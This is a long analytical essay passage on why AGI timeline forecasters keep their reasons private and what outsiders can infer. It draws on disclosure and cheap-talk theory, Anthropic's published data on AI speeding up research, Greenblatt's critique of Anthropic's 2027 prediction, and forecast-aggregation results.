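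Aschenbrenner set out his reasons in a 165-page essay, which gave investors something to judge him by. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker profile listing several predictions that came true, including that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget and that AI would beat people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. By July 2026 his hedge fund had $45 billion in assets, according to Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*.

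An investor gains most by keeping their reasoning private while buying and publishing it afterwards. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth $200 if a forecast comes true. If the investor publishes first and the price rises to $150 before they can buy, their eventual profit falls from 100% to 33%. If they buy first and then publish, they are up 50% as soon as the price reaches $150, before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. They can also publish the broad argument, that AI will need vast numbers of chips, without naming the supplier they expect to run short.

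Disclosure rules limit this kind of secrecy, but they cover only holdings, not the reasons for them. Large investment managers in the US must list many of their American-traded holdings every quarter, and Aschenbrenner's followers read his fund's lists for clues. The lists leave out private companies, most foreign-listed shares and ordinary bets that a share will fall. Beren (2026) warned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* that what looked like a rush to sell might not be a retreat. In July the fund had lost heavily on AI shares bought with borrowed money, its lenders had demanded cash, and it had sold most of its public portfolio to another fund. Readers couldn't tell from the list alone whether the sale was forced or reflected a change of mind about AI.

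On 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors that he still believed superintelligence would arrive in 2028. The letter ran to more than 160 pages and reported a 65% loss for the third quarter. A stock analyst made it public by posting it online, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026).

The letter includes a fair amount of the model behind the date. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology, gives the letter's central estimate that 2027 will bring between two and six years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. Aschenbrenner's main reason is that AI systems are speeding up AI research. He estimates that better methods are already arriving two to three times as fast as before, and that overall progress, which also depends on growth in computing power, is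 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He cites company data as evidence. For example, OpenAI's research staff now get about eight days of work from AI agents for each day a person works, up from 0.7 in May 2025.

The fund wasn't accepting new money when he sent the letter, so he wasn't trying to attract new investors, but he did have to explain to existing ones why they should stay after a terrible quarter. The fund's largest private holding was Anthropic, which would probably be worth more if other people found the letter convincing. Neither these incentives nor the July losses make the forecast wrong, because someone who borrows heavily can run out of money in 2026 even if his forecast for 2028 is right.

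### The cost of showing the working

Forecasters without a fund or an employer still have reasons to publish only a number. Writing up a model takes weeks, and one LessWrong contributor with a messy draft never found the time to do it. Staff at AI companies face the same trade-off. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that a lead researcher at Anthropic said people there were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams often weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of publishing it.

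An explicit model is also much easier to attack than a date alone. Suppose a model has ten independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being roughly right. The chance that at least one is wrong is 65%, so a determined critic will probably find a mistake. Correcting it may barely change the date, but readers will remember that somebody found a mistake. A forecaster who shows more reasoning therefore looks less reliable simply because critics have more to check. For example, Helm-Burger could dispute an earlier forecast's published estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody can dispute the details that Helm-Burger kept private.

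A forecaster who names a date can also look foolish if it passes without the predicted event. Kokotajlo's scenario has 2027 in its title, so if that year ends without AGI, many people will call it a failed prediction, even though he puts most of the probability later. Forecasters can protect themselves most easily by being vague about the date, the milestone or both.

Companies have an extra reason to avoid giving dates, because critics can use a date to judge whether they are prepared. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted AGI by 2026. Transformer reports that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, pointed out that Anthropic had no plan to reach by then the level of security that AGI would require. Without that prediction, the criticism would have been much harder to make.

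Some forecasters turn dated predictions into an advantage. Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies, publishes predictions each year and later grades them. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) mentions several successes, including his prediction that the chipmaker Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm. A miss is less embarrassing when it is one of many fairly small predictions, but someone forecasting AGI may have to stake their reputation on one date.

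### What Anthropic chose to release

Companies also gain from disclosing evidence. It helps them attract staff and money, and a company that wants to influence governments has to give officials some reason to believe it. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, which argues that AI might become able to design and develop its own successors sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It includes a good deal of internal data about Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

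| What Anthropic measured | Result | Important caveat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of new production code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | The tracking had gaps |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Research staff's estimates of their own output | About 4 times as much with AI (median of 130 people) | The true gain was probably lower |
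| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Another copy of Claude judged success |
| Speeding up a program that trains a small model | From about 3 times to about 52 times in a year | Not a speedup of real training |
| Suggesting a better next research step than a person did | From 51% to 64% in about five months | Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone off course |

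Anthropic deserves some credit for its caveats, including one that a company that only wanted to advertise would have left out. It reran the last test on moments when the researcher had made a good choice, and the models did better only about 20% of the time.

The biggest omission is a date for when AI will build its own successors. Anthropic's diagram of AI development labels that stage "20XX?", and the text gives no probability for any year. The text also leaves out Anthropic's training methods and training compute, and it doesn't estimate how much faster the company's AI is improving overall. It says only that AI makes Anthropic "move much faster".

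Outsiders can't fill that last gap from the table. Suppose writing code took 30% of the time needed to improve a model and became eight times as fast. The total time would fall to 0.7 + 0.3/8, or about 74% of what it was, and progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast. If code had taken 60% of the time, progress would be 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic makes the same general point, known as Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. But it doesn't give the shares. (The independent evaluator METR later used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-specified tasks, as 晓静 reports.)

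Anthropic may have left out the date because it didn't know it. The figures it did release support its policy goal of giving the world the option to slow or pause AI development if other leading companies verifiably do the same. They also help Anthropic convince customers that Claude is very good at programming and engineers that the company is an exciting place to work. A company would have published much the same document whether it withheld its methods for fear of accelerating AI or to protect its lead.

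### When safety and profit recommend the same silence

If a company withholds an idea because it would speed AI up dangerously, it also has reason not to use the idea privately, since that would speed AI up too. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that companies may keep such work from their rivals while still wanting the boost for themselves. This suggests a commercial motive rather than a safety one, though not conclusively, because the company might sincerely believe the world is safer if it stays ahead.

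Former DeepMind researchers told the *Financial Times* that the company had become wary of releasing papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. Safety concerns are a poor explanation for this, because a paper showing that a company's model is less safe than a rival's may contain nothing that would help anyone build AGI. Safety concerns also don't explain why companies developing self-driving cars keep crash data from each other, when sharing it could prevent accidents. In interviews, Sandhaus and colleagues found that people in the industry thought of safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

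How much a forecaster loses by staying silent is also evidence of their motive. MIRI chose secrecy even though it expected this to make recruiting harder, so it's fairly easy to believe that its staff were worried about safety. An investor who keeps quiet while buying shares may be just as worried, but their silence isn't evidence of that, because they would have kept quiet anyway.

Forecasters can also have trouble telling which of their own reasons keeps them silent. Suppose the engineer with the new training method owns a large stake in the company. The engineer thinks publishing would be dangerous, and it would also break a contract and make the shares less valuable. As long as all these considerations favour silence, the engineer never has to choose between them and never finds out which one mattered. It's also pleasant to believe that one is keeping quiet to protect the world. The engineer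 can ask, "Would I publish this if my shares were worthless?", but can only guess the answer, having never faced that situation.

The decision may have more than one motive. If a safety researcher thinks the engineer's draft is dangerous and a product manager thinks it would help a competitor, both will reject it. The engineer may hear only the first reason and then sincerely tell others that the company kept the forecast private for safety.

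## What can an outsider conclude from a forecast whose reasons are secret?

*The AI Timelines Scam*, a 2019 post by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, describes an organisation that claims that AGI is near, that many of its reasons for thinking so are secret, and that revealing them would bring AGI even sooner. An outsider has no way to challenge this, because the third claim gives the organisation a reason not to produce evidence for the first.

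Taylor was suspicious mainly because of how AI projects are funded. Anyone who asks for a large sum has to argue that the project is worth it, and an AI project looks more valuable if AI is close. Funders therefore reward people who believe AI will arrive soon, including those who believe it sincerely. To show that this pressure reached well beyond a few organisations, Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the singularity, or runaway machine-driven progress, within ten years.

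Taylor didn't claim to know what anyone was thinking, although "scam" suggests deliberate fraud. Taylor wrote in the comments that you can tell Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme without knowing how conscious he was of lying. Taylor also didn't argue that AGI must be far off because business people think it is close, and agreed that other pressures push people towards mainstream, longer dates. Taylor admitted that the post would have been very different, or would not have existed, if the technical arguments for short timelines had seemed any good. So the accusation depended partly on a judgment about the public arguments, which readers could check for themselves.

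### Everyone has a motive

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objected to calling an honest report of biased reasoning a scam. He pointed out that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, not businesses. His main complaint was that Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines, and that evidence shouldn't change your mind if you could collect the same sort whichever side was right. He thought it would help to survey AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Taylor replied that an equally convincing essay on the other side would have required lying.

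Other commenters suggested some points for that essay. One said that long timelines were the respectable view among AI researchers, while short ones sounded like hype. Researchers who had lived through an "AI winter", when disappointment led to funding cuts, had particular reason to fear another. Another commenter noted that universities and think tanks also benefit from saying a technology brings great opportunities and great risks, since people then need their guidance. Both sides clearly had motives, and it is hard to see how anyone could work out their combined effect.

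The best defence of the organisation used an imaginary researcher called Alice. Alice knows something that makes her expect AGI soon, and the knowledge is dangerous, perhaps because it is the sort of X-and-Y combination that Vaniver worried about. She can't share it, and she can't fully explain why not, because the explanation would reveal part of it. To an outsider, she looks the same as someone with nothing to share. People who treat secret reasons as a sign of fraud would therefore punish Alice for knowing something dangerous.

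Alice's silence also distorts the debate. One commenter imagined someone arguing in public that biological weapons are too hard to use to be worth defending against. An expert who knows this is wrong won't rebut it by explaining how to use them, and may prefer to leave the public with the wrong idea. The sceptics then seem to have won the argument because the experts who disagree didn't answer.

One commenter, who worked on practical uses of deep learning, wrote in 2019 that professionals in the field expected a crash when public opinion turned against AI. Six years later the commenter admitted being "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact, and wrote that the "AI boosters", whatever their incentives, had been right about the direction. This shows how little you learn about a technology by working out who profits from praising it, though it doesn't refute Taylor, who never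 said that AI would disappoint.

### Treating the claim as testimony

Taylor and Alexander were in effect arguing about a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a forecaster has strong private reasons to expect AGI soon. The forecaster then says, "AGI is near, but I can't tell you why." If forecasters with strong reasons are twice as likely to say this as those without, the odds become 2 to 4, or about 33%. If both groups are equally likely to say it, your estimate stays at 20%.

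Now suppose a discreet expert whom you and the forecaster both trust looks at the reasons. The expert confirms strong reasons 90% of the time, but also mistakenly confirms weak ones 20% of the time. A confirmation multiplies the odds that the reasons are strong by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises the probability from 33% to 69%.

The next step is to turn your judgment of the forecaster's reasons into a probability for AGI. For example, you might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving within five years if the reasons are strong and 15% if they aren't.

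| What you have heard | Chance that the reasons are strong | Chance of AGI within five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20% | 24% |
| The claim, equally likely either way | 20% | 24% |
| The claim, twice as likely with strong reasons | 33% | 30% |
| The same claim, and the expert confirms it | 69% | 46% |
| The same claim, and the expert doesn't confirm it | 6% | 18% |

The claim alone raises your estimate by six percentage points, and the expert's confirmation raises it by another sixteen. That is still well below the 60% you would give if you were sure the reasons were strong. Much of the value of asking the expert comes from the bottom row. A forecaster who lets an expert look takes a risk that someone who only makes the claim avoids.

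The ratio of two is invented, and the true ratio could be less than one. If Herd is right that people with the best models of AGI are the least likely to talk about them, then many people with strong reasons won't mention having any. Suppose they claim to have secret reasons half as often as people with weak reasons do. Hearing that claim would then lower the probability that a forecaster's reasons are strong from 20% to 11%.

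### What a biased speaker can still tell you

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different, the listener can learn only a broad category from cheap talk, even if the speaker knows the exact value.

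Suppose a forecaster privately knows when AGI will arrive, while listeners think any time in the next 20 years is equally likely. The forecaster wants them to believe in a date two years too early, perhaps so that they will prepare. Exact dates are then useless, because if listeners believed them, the forecaster would subtract two years from the true date. If listeners expected this and added the two years back, the forecaster would have to subtract four.

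Listeners can still believe a vaguer message. Suppose the forecaster says "soon" if AGI is less than 14 years away and "later" if it is more. Listeners who hear "soon" expect AGI in seven years, the average of that range, and those who hear "later" expect it in 17. If AGI is exactly 14 years away, the forecaster wants listeners to expect it in 12. Both answers miss that by five years, so the forecaster gains nothing by lying at the boundary and would do worse by lying anywhere else. But a forecaster who knows that AGI is three years away and one who knows that it is 13 years away will both say "soon".

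The categories can be finer when the forecaster's interests are closer to the listener's. A forecaster who wanted to shift people's beliefs by only one year could use three categories instead of two, but if the intended shift were five years or more, no message would be worth listening to. A listener who knows that an AI company wants to seem on the verge of success might reasonably take its forecast of "2027" to mean "fairly soon".

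Forecasts aren't always free of consequences, because a date can pass and embarrass the person who named it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases like this, where people can lie but face some penalty for it. The penalty is much larger for a forecast about next year than for one about 2045. That makes it more interesting that in early 2026 some AI company researchers repeated, both publicly and privately, their very early dates for automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind AI 2027, gave these claims only a little weight, noting that many other researchers expected it to take longer. That seems about right, since the researchers making the claims may know something but also work for the companies in question.

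### When silence is bad news

A forecaster with secret reasons announces a date, which is what game theorists call cheap talk, and withholds any evidence behind it that they could show. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a much harsher conclusion about withheld evidence of this kind in 1981, which is that people who stay silent have nothing good to show.

If the strength of each forecaster's evidence were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and everyone kept quiet, listeners would assume the average, 5. Forecasters with evidence stronger than 5 would then do better by showing it. Those still silent would average 2.5, so everyone above 2.5 would show their evidence too. This would continue until only a forecaster with evidence of strength 0 had no reason to show it. Economists call this process unravelling. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes the classical model,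 in which the sender, here the forecaster, ends up voluntarily disclosing everything.

This reasoning implies that the organisation in Taylor's post has no evidence, but it holds only if disclosure doesn't harm the speaker, listeners know that the speaker has evidence, and every speaker wants to push beliefs in the same direction. Forecasts of AI timelines may not meet any of these conditions. The last is doubtful because a forecaster who wants to warn people wants them to expect AGI sooner, while one who fears starting a race may be happy for them to expect it later.

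Robert Verrecchia analysed the case where disclosure harms the person who discloses. Suppose that showing your evidence loses you three points on the same scale. A forecaster with evidence of strength 6 would end up with 3, which is also the average strength of everyone below 6. So everyone below 6 keeps quiet, and listeners correctly rate a silent forecaster at 3. If the loss rises to five points or more, nobody discloses and listeners learn nothing from silence.

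Ronald Dye analysed the case where a speaker may have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. Suppose half of all forecasters have no evidence, and listeners would rate them at 5, the average, if they could identify them. Forecasters with weak evidence can hide among them. In equilibrium, everyone whose evidence is weaker than about 4.1 keeps quiet, and listeners rate silence at about 4.1, so silence is only mildly bad news. Unexplained AI timelines resemble this case because the reasons behind them are a mixture of secrets, unfinished drafts and hunches. Forecasters may also have several pieces of evidence and show only the flattering ones. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) treats this as the same problem, because listeners don't know how much evidence the forecaster started with.

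*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two cases by giving each speaker a disclosure cost that only the speaker knows. If everyone's cost is the same, the result is Verrecchia's model. If the cost is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's, because a speaker with an infinite cost is much like one with nothing to show. In the version that fits AI timelines best, the cost depends on the evidence itself. An insight that would help someone build AGI is a strong reason to expect AGI soon, but it also has a high disclosure cost, for Alice because publishing it is dangerous and for a company because competitors could use it.

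Suppose evidence stronger than 7 is too dangerous to show and all other evidence is safe to show. Forecasters whose evidence is between about 4.7 and 7 will disclose it. Those below 4.7 will keep quiet and hope that listeners think their evidence is dangerous. Listeners will rate a silent forecaster at about 4.7, but only the strongest of the weak group are near that rating. About 39% of silent forecasters have evidence above 7, averaging 8.5, and the other 61% average 2.4. Alice loses nearly four points of credibility by being careful, while the people imitating her gain more than two on average.

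This example also reverses the usual lesson, because silence counts in a forecaster's favor. The chance that a forecaster has evidence stronger than 7 is 30% at first and 39% once the forecaster stays silent. Whether silence counts for or against a forecaster therefore depends on how often strong evidence is dangerous, and outsiders disagree about that too.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which people with private information showed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many listeners were less suspicious of the silence than the theory assumes, unless they got repeated feedback. Nobody gets such feedback on AGI forecasts, so Taylor's suspicion may be a useful corrective even if it is too strong as a rule.

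Secret information also goes out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) applies disclosure theory to a changing situation, where people with recent observations pay to certify them and people with old ones keep quiet. A former AI company employee who still hints at secret reasons two years after leaving may know very little that is both secret and current.

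Outsiders have reason to be cautious about pressing for full disclosure. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that when evidence is costly to gather, a receiver is never worse off, and sometimes better off, if certifying it also costs something, because full disclosure can discourage the sender from gathering evidence. A forecaster who has to publish every result, including the embarrassing ones, may run fewer tests.

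### A date from Anthropic

In a March 2025 blog post about its recommendations to the White House science office for US AI policy, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. That November, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, examined the prediction in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* As far as he knew, no other AI company had an official AGI timeline.

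Anthropic described the milestone by borrowing from an essay by Dario Amodei, who summarized it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

The argument for the date was much less detailed. The formal submission cited "current research trajectories" without saying which ones or how they led to 2027. The strength of the prediction also varied. The blog post said "we expect", the submission said powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and Amodei's essay said it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. The submission also said powerful AI would be built during the current administration, which Greenblatt thought implied a probability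 of perhaps 80% by January 2029. He had to guess what probability the prediction implied for early 2027, and settled on about 50%.

Some readers of his essay looked for clues in Anthropic's finances. The company had projected revenue of up to $70 billion for 2028, which one reader thought far too little for a business that would own a country of geniuses. Another replied that earnings forecasts can't account for an event like that, and a third suspected that AI companies keep their projections low on purpose. Anthropic could have projected that figure whether it still believed its prediction, had dropped it, or had never held it firmly.

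### Working backwards from March 2027

Anthropic hadn't published a path to powerful AI, so Greenblatt built one. He assumed fairly smooth progress and started from the AI 2027 scenario, which reaches a comparable level of ability in September 2027. He estimated that the real world in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. Progress that takes about 27 months in AI 2027 would have to fit into 17, so he compressed the scenario to roughly 60% of its length.

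| Date | How much faster AI makes research engineers | What AI can usually do inside the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Tasks of about an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does the work | Virtually all research engineering |
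| February 2027 | AI does the work | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | | "Powerful AI" |

Task length grows about tenfold between March and June. That is more than three doublings in three months, compared with a long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months.

Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of around 6%, mainly because it would require progress far ahead of the trend. If the trend continued, AI would be able to complete benchmark tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and he expected it to do worse on the messier work inside companies. He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development enough to close the gap in time. He thought that even if engineers worked ten times as fast, overall AI progress might be only about 70% faster. A big enough breakthrough could still make the prediction come true, but he thought those came roughly once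 a decade.

A reader checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, a way to estimate how likely a pattern is to continue. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Since the trend had held for six years, the rule gives a 7/8 chance that it holds for each further year, which implies a chance of a little over a tenth that it breaks upward by early 2027. Only a very large break would produce powerful AI, so 6% looked reasonable, perhaps even high.

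Greenblatt said in advance that if June 2026 looked like the June in his table, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%. He expected progress to be three or four times slower than in the table, so that December 2026 would look roughly like the table's March, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast and AI handling tasks that take nearly a day.

### What 2026 looked like

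The path required events to move about 1.7 times as fast as in AI 2027. Early in 2026, AI Futures Project found that they were moving at about 65% of AI 2027's pace. By that measure, the path required progress more than two and a half times as fast as it was.

Progress then sped up. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is to halve METR's figure to estimate what AI can do inside a company, which gives about 13 hours, or a bit under two working days. That exceeds his forecast of nearly a day but is far short of the many months that the path required by September.

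The figures for engineers' productivity are less clear. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI was making coding twice as fast, already more than Greenblatt expected for research engineering by December. But Kokotajlo's evidence ranged from a METR study that found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, probably an underestimate, to an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 that averaged 4 times. Engineers would have been ahead of the path if the survey were right, but behind where Greenblatt put them in October 2025 if the METR study were. An outsider can't settle this without better data from inside the companies.

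Later evidence suggests that part of Greenblatt's reasoning underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, which is more than he expected even from engineers working ten times as fast. The two measures aren't quite the same, though, and some of the acceleration may have had causes other than AI.

Amodei's description has also partly come true. He wrote that powerful AI would be able to prove unsolved mathematical theorems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. A reader who had dismissed Anthropic's prediction entirely would have been badly surprised by this progress. But the prediction covered most fields at once, and AI that can advance AI research without human help.

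The prediction can still come true, because Greenblatt set July 2027 as the point at which it would have clearly failed. As of early December 2026 that looks unlikely, and his low probability looks better than Anthropic's date. But he expected slower progress in 2026 than actually occurred.

A reader had argued in the comments at the time that the doubling time had already fallen to about three and a half months. Greenblatt replied that he expected roughly five and a half, though somewhat less seemed quite likely. The reader was closer, since METR's figure is 3.6 months. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland made a similar correction in public, and there too people could identify the number that was wrong. According to FutureSearch, which worked on the original forecast with them, they had moved their forecasts for superhuman coders to later dates during 2025, then revised them in April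 2026 because time horizons were doubling every four months, faster than they had assumed.

Nobody could test Anthropic's forecast early in this way. The closest thing to an early test was Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this had not come true, but he also thought the share of code was a poor measure of how much AI was helping. If Anthropic had expected slow progress followed by a sudden jump, then missing every milestone in Greenblatt's table would be little evidence about the company's real reasons, because Greenblatt made the table himself.

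## Why do forecasts combine badly when only the numbers are shared?

A reader who can't check one unexplained forecast may hope to do better by collecting several. If three careful people give roughly the same probability, whether the reader should be more confident than any of them depends on where the three got their evidence.

Suppose you and three forecasters all start with a 20% probability that AGI will arrive within five years. Each forecaster then sees the result of a private test and tells you their estimate is now 50%. Moving from 20% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, such as a positive result from a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if AGI will arrive within five years and 20% of the time if it won't.

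The three forecasters each say "50%", but the right combined forecast depends on how many separate tests they relied on. If they ran three separate tests, you can multiply the ratios, and the odds become 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 94%. If two of them share a test and the third ran another, the answer is 80%. If all three rely on the same test, perhaps an unpublished company result that each heard about from a friend, it's 50%.

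A wrong answer raises the expected Brier score, where lower is better, by the square of the answer's distance from the correct probability.

| Your answer | Expected Brier score if they share one test (50% is right) | Expected Brier score if they ran three tests (94% is right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 61% | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 94% | 0.44 | 0.055 |

The middle row is a hedge based on the one clue in the numbers, which is that all three answers are identical. Perfect agreement is a reason to suspect a common source. Three separate tests would all come out positive about 11% of the time, whereas a single shared test would come out positive 32% of the time. If you began by thinking that one test and three tests were equally likely, three identical answers should make you about 75% confident that there was only one. Your best answer is then 61%.

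The right answer can also be below 50% or above 94%. If the tests never give false alarms at the same time, three positive results prove that AGI is near, so the answer is 100%. If they always give false alarms together but miss AGI on different occasions, the answer is 33%.

You can choose between 50% and 94% without knowing what the test was, as long as you know whether there was one test or three. The forecasters could usually tell you that without giving away the result.

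### Agreement is not the same as accuracy

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that two people who start from the same probabilities can't end up with different ones if their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. This seems to imply that sharing numbers is enough. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, concluded that someone's opinion alone is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

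A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, as Aumann's own example illustrates. Two people want to know the chance that a coin of unknown bias will land heads, and they start out treating every possible bias as equally likely. One has seen some tosses and says 2/3. The other has seen different tosses and says 1/3. The correct answer is 2/3 after a single head, but also after three heads and a tail. The combined answer is therefore 1/2 if both people saw four tosses, but 4/7 if the first saw four and the second saw one. Aumann noted that people who don't know how much evidence is behind the other's number may give more weight to their own.

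Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people who take turns stating and revising their probabilities will eventually agree if there are finitely many things each could have learned. But the probability they agree on can differ from the one they would have reached by showing each other their evidence.

Suppose you and I each toss a coin, see only our own result, and estimate the chance that the two match. We both say 50%, so we agree immediately and never have a reason to change, although we would know the answer for certain if we told each other what we saw. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses essentially this example. Agreement fails here because the two pieces of evidence are complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who already has the other. If they are substitutes,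 so that each is worth less to someone who has the other, and this stays true as the two people learn more about each other's evidence, then people who nearly agree are also nearly right. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) shows that if the pieces of evidence are independent once you fix the true answer, people who have talked until they agree have exchanged everything relevant.

Evidence about AI timelines includes both substitutes and complements. Two people who have each studied benchmark trends hold substitutes, since the second study adds little to the first. A forecaster who knows that technology X works and another who knows that technology Y works hold complements if neither technology is much use alone. People worried about information hazards are most likely to withhold complements.

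Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that wasteful agreement is rare in their model. If you pick the probabilities at random, one exchange of numbers almost always does as well as an exchange of evidence, because different evidence then nearly always leads to different numbers. A listener who knows what evidence was possible can work backwards from 50.3% to what the speaker must have seen. But AGI forecasters say "50%" or "around 2030", which dozens of different bodies of evidence would support, and nobody has a list of the possible evidence.

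Someone who only overhears the exchange is worse off than the participants. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation between two perfectly rational people in which the first four statements are all 25%, and then both people jump to 75%. Each repetition conveys information because the speaker would have said 0% or 100% in some situations that had not yet been ruled out. An eavesdropper who stopped listening after the fourth statement would have heard only agreement on the wrong number. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that any finite series of numbers could come from a rational conversation, provided that nobody contradicts a speaker who claims to be certain.

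Most readers of AI timelines see the forecasters' numbers but don't know what the forecasters believed to begin with. Suppose three forecasters each put the chance of AGI arriving soon at 50%, after starting from the same probability and seeing independent evidence. If they started from 20%, their combined evidence implies a 94% chance. If they started from 50%, their evidence hasn't moved them, and the combined forecast is still 50%. If they started from 80%, each has seen evidence against AGI arriving soon, and the combined forecast is 6%.

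Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, studied how well anyone can combine forecasts in this position. They measured a rule by its regret, which is the most its expected squared error can exceed that of someone who sees all the evidence. Ignoring the forecasters and always saying 50% has a regret of 0.25, and no rule can guarantee less without some restriction on how the forecasters' evidence is related. Their proof uses the same structure as the example of the two coins.

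With two forecasters, modest restrictions on what each might know reduce regret a lot. If one knows everything the other knows and possibly more, averaging their forecasts gives a regret of 0.0625, and the best rule gives 0.0225. Trusting the more extreme forecast does worse than averaging. If the two have independent evidence, you can use the average of their forecasts as a guess at their starting point and then combine the evidence properly, for a regret of 0.026. But with a large number of forecasters whose starting point you don't know, the regret you can guarantee in the worst case rises back towards 0.25, even if their evidence is independent.

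Later work mostly tries to give the person combining the forecasts more information. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) describes research on people who understand each source separately but not how the sources are correlated, and on methods in which forecasters are also asked what they think others will answer. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) warns that simple averaging works especially badly for some arrangements of evidence.

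### How a crowd comes to rest on two tests

The forecasters described so far used only their own evidence, but real forecasters also listen to each other. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of research on what happens when people do this. In an information cascade, people's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence, because what they have seen others do outweighs it.

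Suppose many people, each with a private test of the kind described above, decide one after another whether to change careers to work on AI safety. Each thinks the move is worthwhile if the chance of AGI within five years is at least 40%. They can see earlier people's decisions but not those people's test results.

If the first person's test is positive, they reach 50% and move. The second person infers that result from the move, gets a positive result too, reaches 80% and moves. The third person's test is negative, which only brings 80% down to 50%, so they move anyway. They would have moved whatever the test showed, so the fourth person learns nothing from the third's decision and is in the same position. Everybody moves from then on, relying on the first two tests.

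It's even easier to start a cascade the other way. If the first person's test is negative, they stay put at 6%. Even a positive result would then bring the second person only to 20%, so they and everyone after them also stay put because of that one test. If AGI is less than five years away, there is a 24% chance that the whole crowd ends up staying put, no matter how large it is. Someone who ignored the crowd and used only their own test would be wrong 20% of the time. The crowd does much better if AGI isn't near, going wrong about 5% of the time. Had people published their test results, a large crowd would almost certainly have reached the right answer in both cases.

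The people in this example are making no mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that in the simplest version of the model, seeing other people's choices helps less than half as much as seeing their evidence would. They also point out that such cascades are fragile. Everyone knows that the crowd is relying on very little evidence, so one new public result can reverse the cascade.

Timelines are numbers rather than yes-or-no decisions, which should help. When people can report any number, even a small change in their evidence changes their answer, so strict cascades mostly disappear. The third person in the first sequence would say 50% instead of 94%, so you could work out that their test was negative. But you could only do this if you knew they had already heard from the other two.

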